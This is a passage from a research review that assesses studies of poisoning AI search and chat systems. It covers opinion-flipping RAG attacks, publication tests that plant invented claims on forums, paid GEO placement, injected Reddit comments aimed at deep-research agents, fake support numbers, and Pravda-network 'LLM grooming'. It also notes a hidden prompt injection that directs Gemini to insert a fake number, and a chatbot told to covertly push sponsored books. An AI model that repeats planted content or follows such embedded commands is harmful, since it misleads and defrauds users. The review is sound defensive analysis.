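Readers may ignore a manipulated answer, disagree with it or notice that something is wrong, so an attacker who shifts a third of a system's answers has not necessarily changed anyone's mind. The Wuhan group tested its three opinion attacks on people as well as on models. In each test, readers' opinions differed in the direction the attacker wanted, but the studies were small. Other researchers ran larger experiments in which they wrote or prompted the slanted answers themselves instead of poisoning documents. These experiments also found that one-sided answers move opinions, though the most comparable one found a smaller effect.

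### Two studies that measured opinion once

To test FlippedRAG, Chen and colleagues divided 54 people into two groups of 27. Both groups consulted a simple question-answering service about three controversial topics, one group before the researchers poisoned the service's documents and the other afterwards. The participants, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, then rated their opinion on each topic from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

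The test of Topic-FlipRAG had nearly the same design, with 54 college students, again in two groups of 27. Each student had three rounds of questions and answers on two topics. The table gives the average opinion in each group, with the Topic-FlipRAG scores converted from a 0–1 scale back to a seven-point scale.

| Attack | Topic | Attacker's side | Clean system | Poisoned system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
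| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 |
| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Becoming vegetarian | For | 3.7 | 4.7 | +1.0 |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Colonising space | Against | 5.6 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

The three differences in FlippedRAG average 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale's range. This is presumably the source of the "20% shift in user cognition" that Chen and colleagues report. The 20% is a distance along the scale, not the share of people who changed their minds.

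Neither study measured opinions beforehand, so the comparison depends on the two groups having started out alike. Random assignment would make that likely, but neither paper mentions it. Chen and colleagues found a statistically significant difference on all three topics, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the groups may have differed from the start. The result for genetically modified organisms is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.04 to 1.30 points, so the true difference could be close to zero. The interval for medical aid in dying runs from about 1.1 to 3.0. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one session with a question-answering service, on a subject about which many people have firm moral or religious views, and some of the difference may have existed before anyone read an answer.

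### DiscourseFlip's 51%, 24% and 85%

Gong and colleagues corrected both weaknesses when they tested DiscourseFlip. They randomly assigned 81 college students to three groups and chose two topics, Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. One group used a clean system and another used a poisoned one. Both groups completed four rounds of questions and answers per topic and rated their opinions before and after. The third group also used the poisoned system, but its task was to judge whether the answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

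The paper's main results are that 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's side, that the average change in polarity was 24%, and that over 85% noticed no manipulation or misidentified its target. All three figures need some explanation.

The first figure is more exactly 51.85%, which corresponds to 14 people in a group of 27. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from roughly 34% to 69%. A bigger problem is that Gong and colleagues give no matching percentage for the control group. They describe its opinions as largely stable, but some people will always give a slightly different rating the second time, and others may learn something from four unmanipulated answers. Estimating the attack's effect would require subtracting the share of the control group that moved in the same direction from the 51.85%.

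The average change was 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether these averages cover everyone in the group or only the people who moved towards the attacker's side. If they cover everyone, opinions moved by about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, somewhat more than in most of the earlier comparisons. Otherwise, the average for the whole group was at most about half that.

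The third figure combines two very different reactions.

| What the third group concluded | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation aimed at the real target | 22% | 7% |
| Manipulation aimed at something else | 52% | 41% |
| No manipulation | 26% | 52% |

Averaged over the two topics, 85% of students failed to identify the target, but about 61% suspected manipulation. Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack is "largely imperceptible to users", which is hard to reconcile with the 61% figure. Some students who named the wrong target may also have been partly right, since DiscourseFlip slants answers on related subjects too, and they may have noticed one of those.

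The 61% doesn't show that the students could recognise manipulation, though, because the researchers had asked them to look for it and nobody in the study judged clean answers in the same way. If students would have suspected 61% of clean answers too, they couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Another group of 27, judging the clean system, would have shown whether they could.

### One-sided summaries in larger trials

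Researchers studied how people respond to slanted assistants before they tested readers with poisoned RAG systems. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without knowing which kind it was. The chatbot's slant influenced their opinions and decisions whether or not it matched their own politics.

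Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent counterpart to the attack studies, a trial reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They preregistered their main hypotheses and recruited 2,004 US adults. Each participant viewed a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page always listed twelve results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. For about four fifths of participants, the page also included a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated the food or practice on three six-point scales.

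Compared with the group that saw no summary, people who read about benefits were 0.375 points more favourable and people who read about harms were 0.398 points less favourable. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings vary. The differences in Chen and colleagues' study are larger and work out to between 0.6 and 1.2 standard deviations.

A comparison with a control group that read no summary can't rule out that any summary, even a balanced one, would have changed attitudes. Comparing the two slanted versions avoids that problem, because both groups read a summary of the same length. Their attitudes differed by about 0.77 points, so the direction of the slant mattered. Half of that gap, the distance from a notional midpoint to either group, is about 8% of the scale's length. The equivalent figures in the attack studies average 20% for FlippedRAG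 and 17% for Topic-FlipRAG.

The summaries contained only information that was also in the results below them. They changed opinions purely by selection, as stance poisoning does, even though the omitted arguments were on the same page. A person who consults a poisoned system usually sees only the answer and its sources, which may explain part of the larger effect in the attack studies. Several rounds of answers may also be more persuasive than one short summary. But small studies produce unusually large estimates more often than big ones do, and the developers of an attack have more reason to publish such estimates. The existing data can't distinguish between these explanations.

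Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by about 0.35 points. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either, but they changed attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the subject. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity only after participants had seen the page, so the summary might already have changed how well informed they felt.

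In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people shifted their beliefs away from the AI's stance in 19.3% of trials. Much of this seems to have been confusion rather than resistance, since it happened in 75% of the cases where people had misunderstood the AI's stance and in 13% of the others. People who were less certain at the start were also more likely to shift away from the AI's stance. An attacker who makes an answer subtler to avoid suspicion may therefore fail to persuade some readers because they don't see which side it takes.

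### Noticing without being asked to look

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to ordinary searches, which users do not begin by looking for manipulation. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, and they asked participants about bias only after they had chosen.

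When the chatbot was told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Only 22.3% of those who used this chatbot reported any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the model to hide its intent, fewer participants (40.7%) chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% noticed the bias. They also calculated a combined score for noticing the bias and naming the right books, which was 17.9% for the openly persuasive chatbot and 9.5% for the covert one.

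Those who did notice usually knew what the chatbot was promoting, correctly naming sponsored books 80% of the time with the open version and 68% with the covert one. In DiscourseFlip's detection group, suspicion was widespread but identification was poor. The instructions probably explain the difference in suspicion. A recommended book is also much easier to identify than a slant spread over several political questions. Most users of a poisoned system would not have been told to look for anything, so the low rates of noticing in Salvi and colleagues' study are probably the better guide to how often they would become suspicious.

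The persuasion rate is a poorer guide to the effect of manipulated documents, because the operator told the model to persuade, and a model that summarises one-sided documents has no such instruction. In another condition, the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. There, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than with the search page. Moving items up the list had little effect in this experiment unless the model also argued for them. An opinion attack usually involves both higher placement and argument, since the generator repeats the arguments in the documents that reach it.

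Warnings have had mixed results. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored product, which was not significantly lower than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels. By contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that an AI persuaded people less when they had first read a warning that it might favour progressive or conservative positions. Perhaps people doubt an argument if they suspect a partisan slant, but still think a sponsored book could be good. An operator can only warn users about a slant it knows about, so it cannot warn them about a poisoning attack it has missed.

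### Do citations make a false answer more believable?

All three attack studies asked about opinions. None tested whether readers believe a planted falsehood, such as a wrong date for Alder Valley's four-day week, or whether a link to the planted page makes the falsehood more convincing.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides the best available evidence on citations. In this preregistered experiment, 4,927 participants representative of US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some answers had no reference links. In the rest, some references were accurate and others were broken, invalid or invented. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

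References increased trust, and invalid ones increased it as much as valid ones. References also made people more willing to share the answer with a friend. On average, participants trusted identical information less when it had an AI label than when it appeared as ordinary search results, but references restored some of that trust, even when they were invalid. The effect of references on trust was significant for the questions on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six, which included gun control, immigration and vaccines.

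Li and Aral varied the references and kept the answers the same, so they did not test trust in false answers directly. They reasonably infer that such designs can raise trust in inaccurate information, but this assumes that readers respond to a false answer as they do to a true one. A link would probably raise trust in a plausible false answer about an unfamiliar subject, but it might not help an obviously wrong one.

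People who did not penalise a broken or invented reference are also unlikely to object to a planted page, because the page exists and supports the answer. An experiment could test this directly by showing readers true and planted answers, each with and without a source.

### Beyond a single session

None of the attack studies shows how long a changed opinion lasts. The participants gave their final ratings after a few rounds of answers, and Xu and colleagues also measured attitudes right after people had viewed the page. Someone who has just read four favourable answers can easily recall their arguments, and may also guess which response the researchers expect. A follow-up a month later would be a much harder test. However, someone who consults the same poisoned system every week might change their opinion more than they would in one sitting.

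The strength of people's existing views matters too. Gong and colleagues do not report where their students lived, but they probably recruited them at Wuhan, in which case few may have held strong views about Joe Biden. Choosing a free e-book takes even less commitment, and around two thirds of Salvi and colleagues' participants preferred a dollar to the book they had picked.

The reader studies may also overstate the attacks' average effect on users. DiscourseFlip moved only a minority of answers in the laboratory, but Gong and colleagues do not report how many of the answers their students read had moved. If most had, the students' average shift reflects exposure to successful attacks, and the average across everyone who used such a system would be lower. The same uncertainty applies to the other two attacks.

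Telling people about the manipulation afterward may not fully reverse its effect. After the shopping task, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had sponsored and let participants choose again between their book and the dollar. In the groups that had talked with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points, and most of those who had first kept it did so again.

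## Publication tests on live AI search and reported incidents

Most of the laboratory experiments start with the planted text already in the knowledge base. On the open web, an attacker must first publish the text on a site that accepts it and leaves it up. A crawler must then find the page, the search service must return it for the user's question, and the system must select it from the other results before the generator can use it.

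In publication tests, researchers carry out the whole sequence, posting something on the web, asking live services about it and checking whether it appears in the answers. They have much less control than in a laboratory, since they can't see the retriever or stop other people from publishing. They also can't responsibly post dangerous falsehoods, so they use harmless made-up claims, which limits how far the results apply to subjects people care about.

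### Where ten services find their sources

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first worked out where to publish. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search services: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services, including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen. The questions asked for product recommendations, technical facts, news and opinions, with roughly equal numbers in Chinese and English. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied more than a third of the citations, averaging 52 per question, while Qwen averaged fewer than seven.

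The 20 most-cited domains accounted for 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, Baidu's service, and 20.5% of those from DeepSeek, the least concentrated of the ten services. Some services favoured their owner's sites. A quarter of the citations from Doubao, which ByteDance owns, went to ByteDance's own domains, 13.5 times the share that those domains received from other services. For an average pair of services, only about a fifth of the domains on either top-20 list appeared on both, so an attacker would have to choose sites with a particular service in mind.

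Many of the favoured sites let ordinary people publish. Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. They rated the barriers to both registering and posting as low or medium on 15 platforms. Reddit, which was cited 572 times, was among the harder ones because new accounts need a record of well-received contributions and moderators delete posts readily. Liu and colleagues use the term "citation-governance gap" for the general problem that the publishing platform decides who can post but a different company decides whether to present the post as evidence.

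### An invented concept and two harder topics

For the main experiment, in April 2026, the researchers picked nine platforms that the services had often cited and published three articles on each, one per topic. The topics were a nonexistent spaceflight technique called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented ergonomic keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

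Every article contained made-up names and figures as markers. Liu and colleagues had first checked that these did not appear in the services' answers or in web searches, so any marker that later appeared in an answer had almost certainly come from their articles. They asked each service the same questions every day for a week.

Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. Far fewer cited articles on the other two topics. The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes the 1,004 answers collected over the week were divided equally among the three topics.

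| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article, after the first citation | Answers containing a marker, after the first citation | Answers citing an article, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% | about 39% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% | about 9% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% | about 5% |

The two middle columns cover only the period from the day a service first cited an article on the topic, so they exclude services that never cited one. This is reasonable for studying what happens after a service finds a page, but it overstates how many users would have seen the planted material. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

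A citation shows that a service selected a page, while a marker shows that some of the page's content reached the reader. After Perplexity first cited the articles about the concept, it cited them in 37% of its answers, but no marker ever appeared in the text. Grok cited an article in 94% of its answers on the concept, and markers appeared in 53% of those answers. A service that lists dozens of sources per question can cite a page without relying on it much.

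An invented concept is the easiest case. If someone asks what the Cactus Gravity Protocol is, the only relevant pages are the planted ones, and nothing the model learned in training contradicts them. This is a perfect example of a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that whatever has been published dominates the search results. However, nobody has any reason to ask about a concept the attacker invented.

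The keyboard was just as fictitious as the protocol, so the absence of earlier pages about it can't have been enough. Its questions were about which keyboard suits a given use, how products compare and whether to buy, and plenty of genuine pages cover those subjects. Competition from those pages probably mattered more than whether the product was new. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate one cause, since the topics also differed in what the questions asked for.

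Of these live tests, the programmer debate came closest to testing opinion manipulation, though only loosely. The markers, an invented research firm and its statistics, appeared in three of the 85 answers counted, which shows that planted pages have trouble getting into answers about a well-covered debate. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this test did not score the answers' stance, so an article could have shifted an answer's position without leaving a marker in it.

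A follow-up with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park, suggests that the result for the protocol was not a fluke. With only three posts per topic, nine of the ten topics produced a citation or a marker within a week. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the services seem to have misread. Across all 2,100 answers, covering every day and service, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. DeepSeek cited no posts on any of the ten topics.

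Real data voids are common enough to matter. Few pages would discuss the school calendar in a district the size of Alder Valley, and a new shop or a little-known person may have hardly any coverage. People ask about these subjects, and the test on inventions is probably a better guide to them than the test on programmers.

### Where to post, how often and for how long

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of site with five pairs of articles about obscure but real travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length, but one was on a site the services cited often and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to show up. The researchers then kept adding articles to the other sites. The most successful of these needed 20 articles before one service cited it or repeated a marker.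 On a self-hosted WordPress site, 40 articles went uncited for a week.

Five pairs are too few to estimate how much publishing on bad sites would match publishing on a good one, and the researchers don't offer an estimate. But the result suggests that publishing more is a poor substitute for publishing on good sites.

To test volume separately, the researchers posted between one and 20 articles on Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing platform, using a different invented gadget for each number of articles. Citations rose from 24 for the gadget with one article to 128 for the gadget with 20. The researchers put five questions per gadget to ten services. If they asked each question once, there were only 50 answers per gadget, and the single article was already cited in about half of them. Most of the increase must then have come from answers that cited several of the posts, which may make a claim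 look better supported but doesn't bring it to five times as many readers. Differences in the gadgets' subjects and publication dates may also explain some of the increase.

Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao continued to cite the deleted material about the concept until the test ended, presumably from a stored copy. A false page may therefore continue to affect answers for some time after an operator or a victim gets it taken down.

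### Visibility for sale

Companies already sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), a name modeled on search engine optimization. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as rewriting a business's own pages so that AI search can find clear facts in them, or monitoring how often assistants mention its brand. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some also offered to distribute a client's material across several publishing platforms.

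The researchers bought the cheapest option from a Chinese provider for $14. They posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication, and supplied material about an invented imaging method. They paid at 18:16, and by 18:44 the provider had published 13 posts on five platforms. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the markers. Before the purchase, neither the ten AI services nor three ordinary search engines had returned the markers, so the link between the payment and the answer is unusually well documented.

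The evidence is still limited to one purchase, one topic and one answer, and the topic was again a complete data void. The purchase shows that this GEO company published false technical claims within half an hour. It doesn't show that GEO companies knowingly publish falsehoods, because the provider may have believed the material was genuine. The company also used accounts with a history of posts on unrelated commercial subjects, so readers could not tell who was behind the material. By the test applied earlier to the teachers' union, that concealment makes the service an attack rather than advocacy, whether or not the client's claims are true.

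Liu and colleagues do not claim that a publisher can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They excluded health, finance, politics and public safety from the experiments, so the tests provide no direct evidence on the subjects where a false answer would do the most harm. They reported their findings to all ten services before publication. Six, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Doubao, acknowledged the report and said they would consider it in future product work.

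### One forum page, many questions

Publishing a new page and waiting for a service to find it is slow and uncertain. An attacker could instead add a sentence to a page that the service already uses. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech examined this possibility in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents break a question into many web searches, read the results and write a long report with citations. The researchers found that searches on one subject kept returning the same few discussions, so running many searches may protect an agent less from a single bad page than one might expect.

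Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 subjects through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. In almost every subject, at least one such page came up for two or more differently worded questions. An attacker who can comment on that page doesn't need to know how a user will phrase the question or which searches the agent will make.

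Zhang and colleagues altered search results with an emulator, without posting anything on the web. The emulator passed the agent's searches to a real search service and, if the chosen page appeared in the results, added about 13 words to that page's snippet. The added words recommended a fictitious restaurant, dating app or other product. If the page did not appear, the emulator returned the results unchanged.

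The study separates three outcomes. Exposure means the agent received the altered text, citation means it cited the altered page, and mention means the final report named the invented product. The table gives the results for one altered page per subject and for a later test on medical supplements.

| System and questions | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
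| Co-STORM, 11 subjects | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM, 11 subjects | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink, 11 subjects | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, supplements | 21.5% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

No report mentioned an invented product without exposure, so the chance of a mention is a product of two rates, as it was for PoisonedRAG:

Pr(mention) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(mention given exposure).

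For Co-STORM on the 11 subjects, that is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. According to the paper's abstract, reports cited the attacker's content 38% to 51% of the time, but those figures match the last column of the table, which counts mentions rather than citations and includes only runs in which the agent received the planted text. A user who asks one of these questions doesn't know whether the planted page will come up, so the mention column, at 22% to 37%, is the better estimate of the risk.

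Zhang and colleagues added a supplement test after moderators of supplement communities on Reddit acknowledged that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. The researchers collected 460 questions from posts in such communities and had the emulator plant a testimonial for a nonexistent compound. When Co-STORM received the testimonial, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% rate for products in the main test. But it received the planted text only about a third as often as in the main test, because the questions covered a much wider range of substances. As a result, only 46 of the 460 reports (10%) named the compound.

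The first attack reached three times as large a share of users as the second, although the conditional figures alone make the two look about equally successful. One report in ten is still a disturbing rate for a compound that someone might try to buy and swallow. Zhang and colleagues describe these reports as recommending the compound, but they counted any report that named it. The example they print repeats a claim that some users had switched to the compound and got better results, which is weaker than advice to take it but may have much the same effect on a reader.

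The choice of questions probably raised the figure. The researchers kept only substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, so the planted testimonial had few reliable pages to compete with. In the main test, which asked more generally about supplements for building muscle or losing weight, Co-STORM never received the altered text.

The rate of mentions also depended on what was planted. After exposure, Co-STORM mentioned a fictitious roadside assistance company in 67% of its reports, and STORM did so in all of its reports. For a fictitious cryptocurrency, the rates were 30% for Co-STORM and zero for STORM. The researchers suggest that an unknown breakdown service fits easily into a list of alternatives, whereas an unknown currency arouses more suspicion.

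Three features of the emulator favour the attacker. It assumes that the planted sentence stays on the page, and Zhang and colleagues did not test how long moderators would leave it there. Liu and colleagues' difficulties with Reddit suggest that many comments from new accounts would disappear. If half disappeared before a search engine indexed them, the 10% for supplements would fall to 5%. The emulator also places the planted sentence in the search snippet, which is about 25 words long, whereas a real search engine would usually choose other words from a long discussion. Finally, all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

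A second experiment tested whether the attack still works when the agents read full pages instead of short snippets. The researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the least favourable position, and altered three pages per subject instead of one. The planted words made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but mentions still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the planted sentence taking up half of a short snippet, although it needed more pages and a longer planted text to do nearly as well.

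The results for commercial agents cover only citations, because testing the attack on them would have meant posting falsehoods on the real web. On the same 176 questions, user-written sites received 623 of the 5,157 citations (12%) in Gemini Deep Research's reports. OpenAI's Deep Research cited such sites three times in 748 citations. These counts suggest that the two products differ greatly in how much they rely on pages that strangers can edit, although OpenAI's may have read pages that it did not cite.

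### The hot-dog champion

The best-known publication test took the BBC journalist Thomas Germain 20 minutes. In February 2026 he put a page on his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself at the top, based on a South Dakota championship he had made up. As he recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, both systems soon repeated his claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) adds that ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the claims within 24 hours and that Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not.

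The demonstration proves that an ordinary person could put a falsehood into the answers of two leading assistants without special tools or access, since one success is enough to show that this is possible. The planted text almost certainly caused those answers, because nobody else had written about the championship and its name therefore worked like one of Liu and colleagues' markers.

This test can't show how often such an attempt succeeds. It used one page on one subject, and it would not have become a news article if the chatbots had ignored the page. The subject was also a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data showed no interest in it, which made it easy to dominate. Germain probably could not have done the same in 20 minutes with a well-covered subject, such as the world's best-known tennis player.

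His success on a personal website seems to conflict with the 40 WordPress articles that no service cited. The reason may be that the WordPress articles were about real places that other people had described, while no other page covered his subject. An established journalist's site may also rank higher than a new one, and the two tests may have involved different services. A fair test would publish the same invented claim on an old personal site and a new one. Without such a test, neither result supports a general rule about personal websites.

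### False support contacts

In September 2026 Vigilance Security reported a campaign known as Dark Sourcery, which the trade publication Dark Reading also covered. According to *Израильские эксперты* (2026), an article on the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the attackers got false phone numbers, email addresses and links into the answers of AI systems. A false phone number for a bank, for example, can connect a caller to a thief. The article's headline names ChatGPT and Gemini.

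Unlike the experiments, this case involves a question that already has a correct answer. A company's real support number usually appears on an official page, so an attacker who succeeds has displaced or outranked it. Phone numbers may be an easier target than other facts if, as Sui and colleagues suspected, models memorise numbers less well.

An incident report can establish that false contacts reached the answers and, if investigators trace the pages, how they got there. A phone number is easy to trace because it is unique. To estimate the risk to the public, investigators would need to ask for many companies' numbers repeatedly and count how often a false one came back. They would also need to know how many people called to estimate the losses. A security company finds campaigns by looking for them, so its discoveries are weak evidence of how common such campaigns are.

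Before Dark Sourcery, the security company Aurascape described how fraudsters got their own phone numbers into answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, as Gizmodo reported. Aurascape and the company behind Dark Sourcery both sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but two independent accounts of the same fraud are more credible than one.

JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* reports that, after earlier cases of fake numbers, a Google spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company had acted against several of the numbers and was still working on improvements. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had referred to were gone. Their removal may not have ended the problem at once, given that Doubao kept citing articles long after Liu and colleagues had deleted them. JikGuard's article also describes a prompt injection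 in which a hidden command tells Gemini to include a fake number in its summary.

The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands fared worse, possibly because they have fewer genuine pages to compete with the fakes.

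These percentages measure how often shoppers met a risky site, not how often someone tried to manipulate an AI system. Fraudsters built fake shops to catch people using ordinary search engines long before chatbots gave shopping advice, and some of these sites may have appeared in the answers without any effort by their owners.

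## Audits of what deployed assistants say and cite

Auditors start from the answers that public assistants give, whereas researchers who run a publication test start from a page they know is false because they wrote it. Auditors put a list of questions to the assistants, often several times and in more than one language, and code the replies. The codes typically record whether an answer repeats or corrects a known false claim and which websites it cites. The resulting percentages measure exposure, meaning how often someone who asked those questions would encounter the claim or the source.

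An audit rarely shows whether someone caused a false answer on purpose. Suppose an auditor asks ten assistants when Alder Valley's four-day week began, and three give the same wrong date, "August 2019", and cite the same page. Whoever wrote the page may have planted the date, copied it from a faulty article or mistyped it, and the assistants' answers would look the same in each case. To establish intent, investigators need other evidence, such as leaked plans. Most of the audits described here concern Russian propaganda, for which fact-checkers have already listed many false claims and the sites that spread them.

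### The dispute over the Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed a group of websites that repackage pro-Kremlin material in many languages. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, calls the group the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard took this as a sign that propagandists had begun publishing falsehoods online for AI systems to pick up.

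Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They said that NewsGuard had not released its full list of questions or its coding rules, and that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also objected that it had not separated answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

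They then ran their own test on a single day in April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. They coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

How often the chatbots cited the Pravda network depended heavily on the question. Three questions concerned widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers to them cited it. The last five closely followed stories that only Pravda sites carried, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of 160 answers cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues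 conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, meaning that hardly anyone else had written about the claims.

The average was 8%, but the rate differed widely between products. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site and Grok did so six times in 104 answers, which leaves 28 of 104, or more than a quarter, for Copilot.

The data-void explanation also explains the citations better than the false statements. Only four of the 21 false answers cited a Pravda link in support of a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, and its errors may have come from other websites, from its training or from ordinary hallucination. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely, because different chatbots gave false answers to the same questions and none of them invented links, but they didn't test for it.

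The re-test's 5% figure does not prove that NewsGuard miscounted, because only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report and the two teams used different rules for what counts as repetition. The re-test does show that NewsGuard's 33% figure was a poor guide to how chatbots handle Kremlin claims in general.

### Two routes for LLM grooming

A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) defines AI grooming, usually called LLM grooming, as the coordinated planting of falsehoods online to sway what chatbots and AI search tools tell people. The planted text can reach an answer by two routes. In the first, a developer crawls the pages and trains a model on them, and the model later repeats the claims from memory. This is slow, and the effect can last as long as the model stays in use. In the second, an assistant searches the web when a user asks a question and retrieves the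 page directly. Only the second route manipulates retrieved context. Miller makes the same distinction in *AI Manipulation* and notes that poisoning through retrieval works without changing the model.

Auditors often can't tell whether a claim came from a page the assistant retrieved or from the model's training. A link to a planted page suggests retrieval, and so does an answer about an event after the model's training ended. A missing link doesn't rule out retrieval, however. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit, found in its audit of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Auditors could learn more by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

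Alyukov and colleagues present grooming and data voids as competing explanations, but both can be true. A data void explains why a search returned a page, while grooming concerns why somebody published it. They accept that a campaign could target particular voids but doubt that Pravda does, since its sites mass-translate whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is reasonable evidence against careful targeting but weaker evidence against an intention to influence AI systems, because a network that publishes enough will fill some voids without targeting them.

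Evidence of intent to influence language models' answers has come from outside the audits. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), of the Armenian news organisation CivilNet, cite an estimate that the Pravda network publishes more than three million articles a year. They also describe leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, that set out a plan for tens of thousands of cloned websites. The planners expected the material to reach language models as well and shape their answers. The plan doesn't show that the method works, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that those running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

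### What the assistants cite

In November 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published by far the largest of these audits. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews gave around that year's Latvian parliamentary election. The assistants cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, and these shares varied substantially between assistants.

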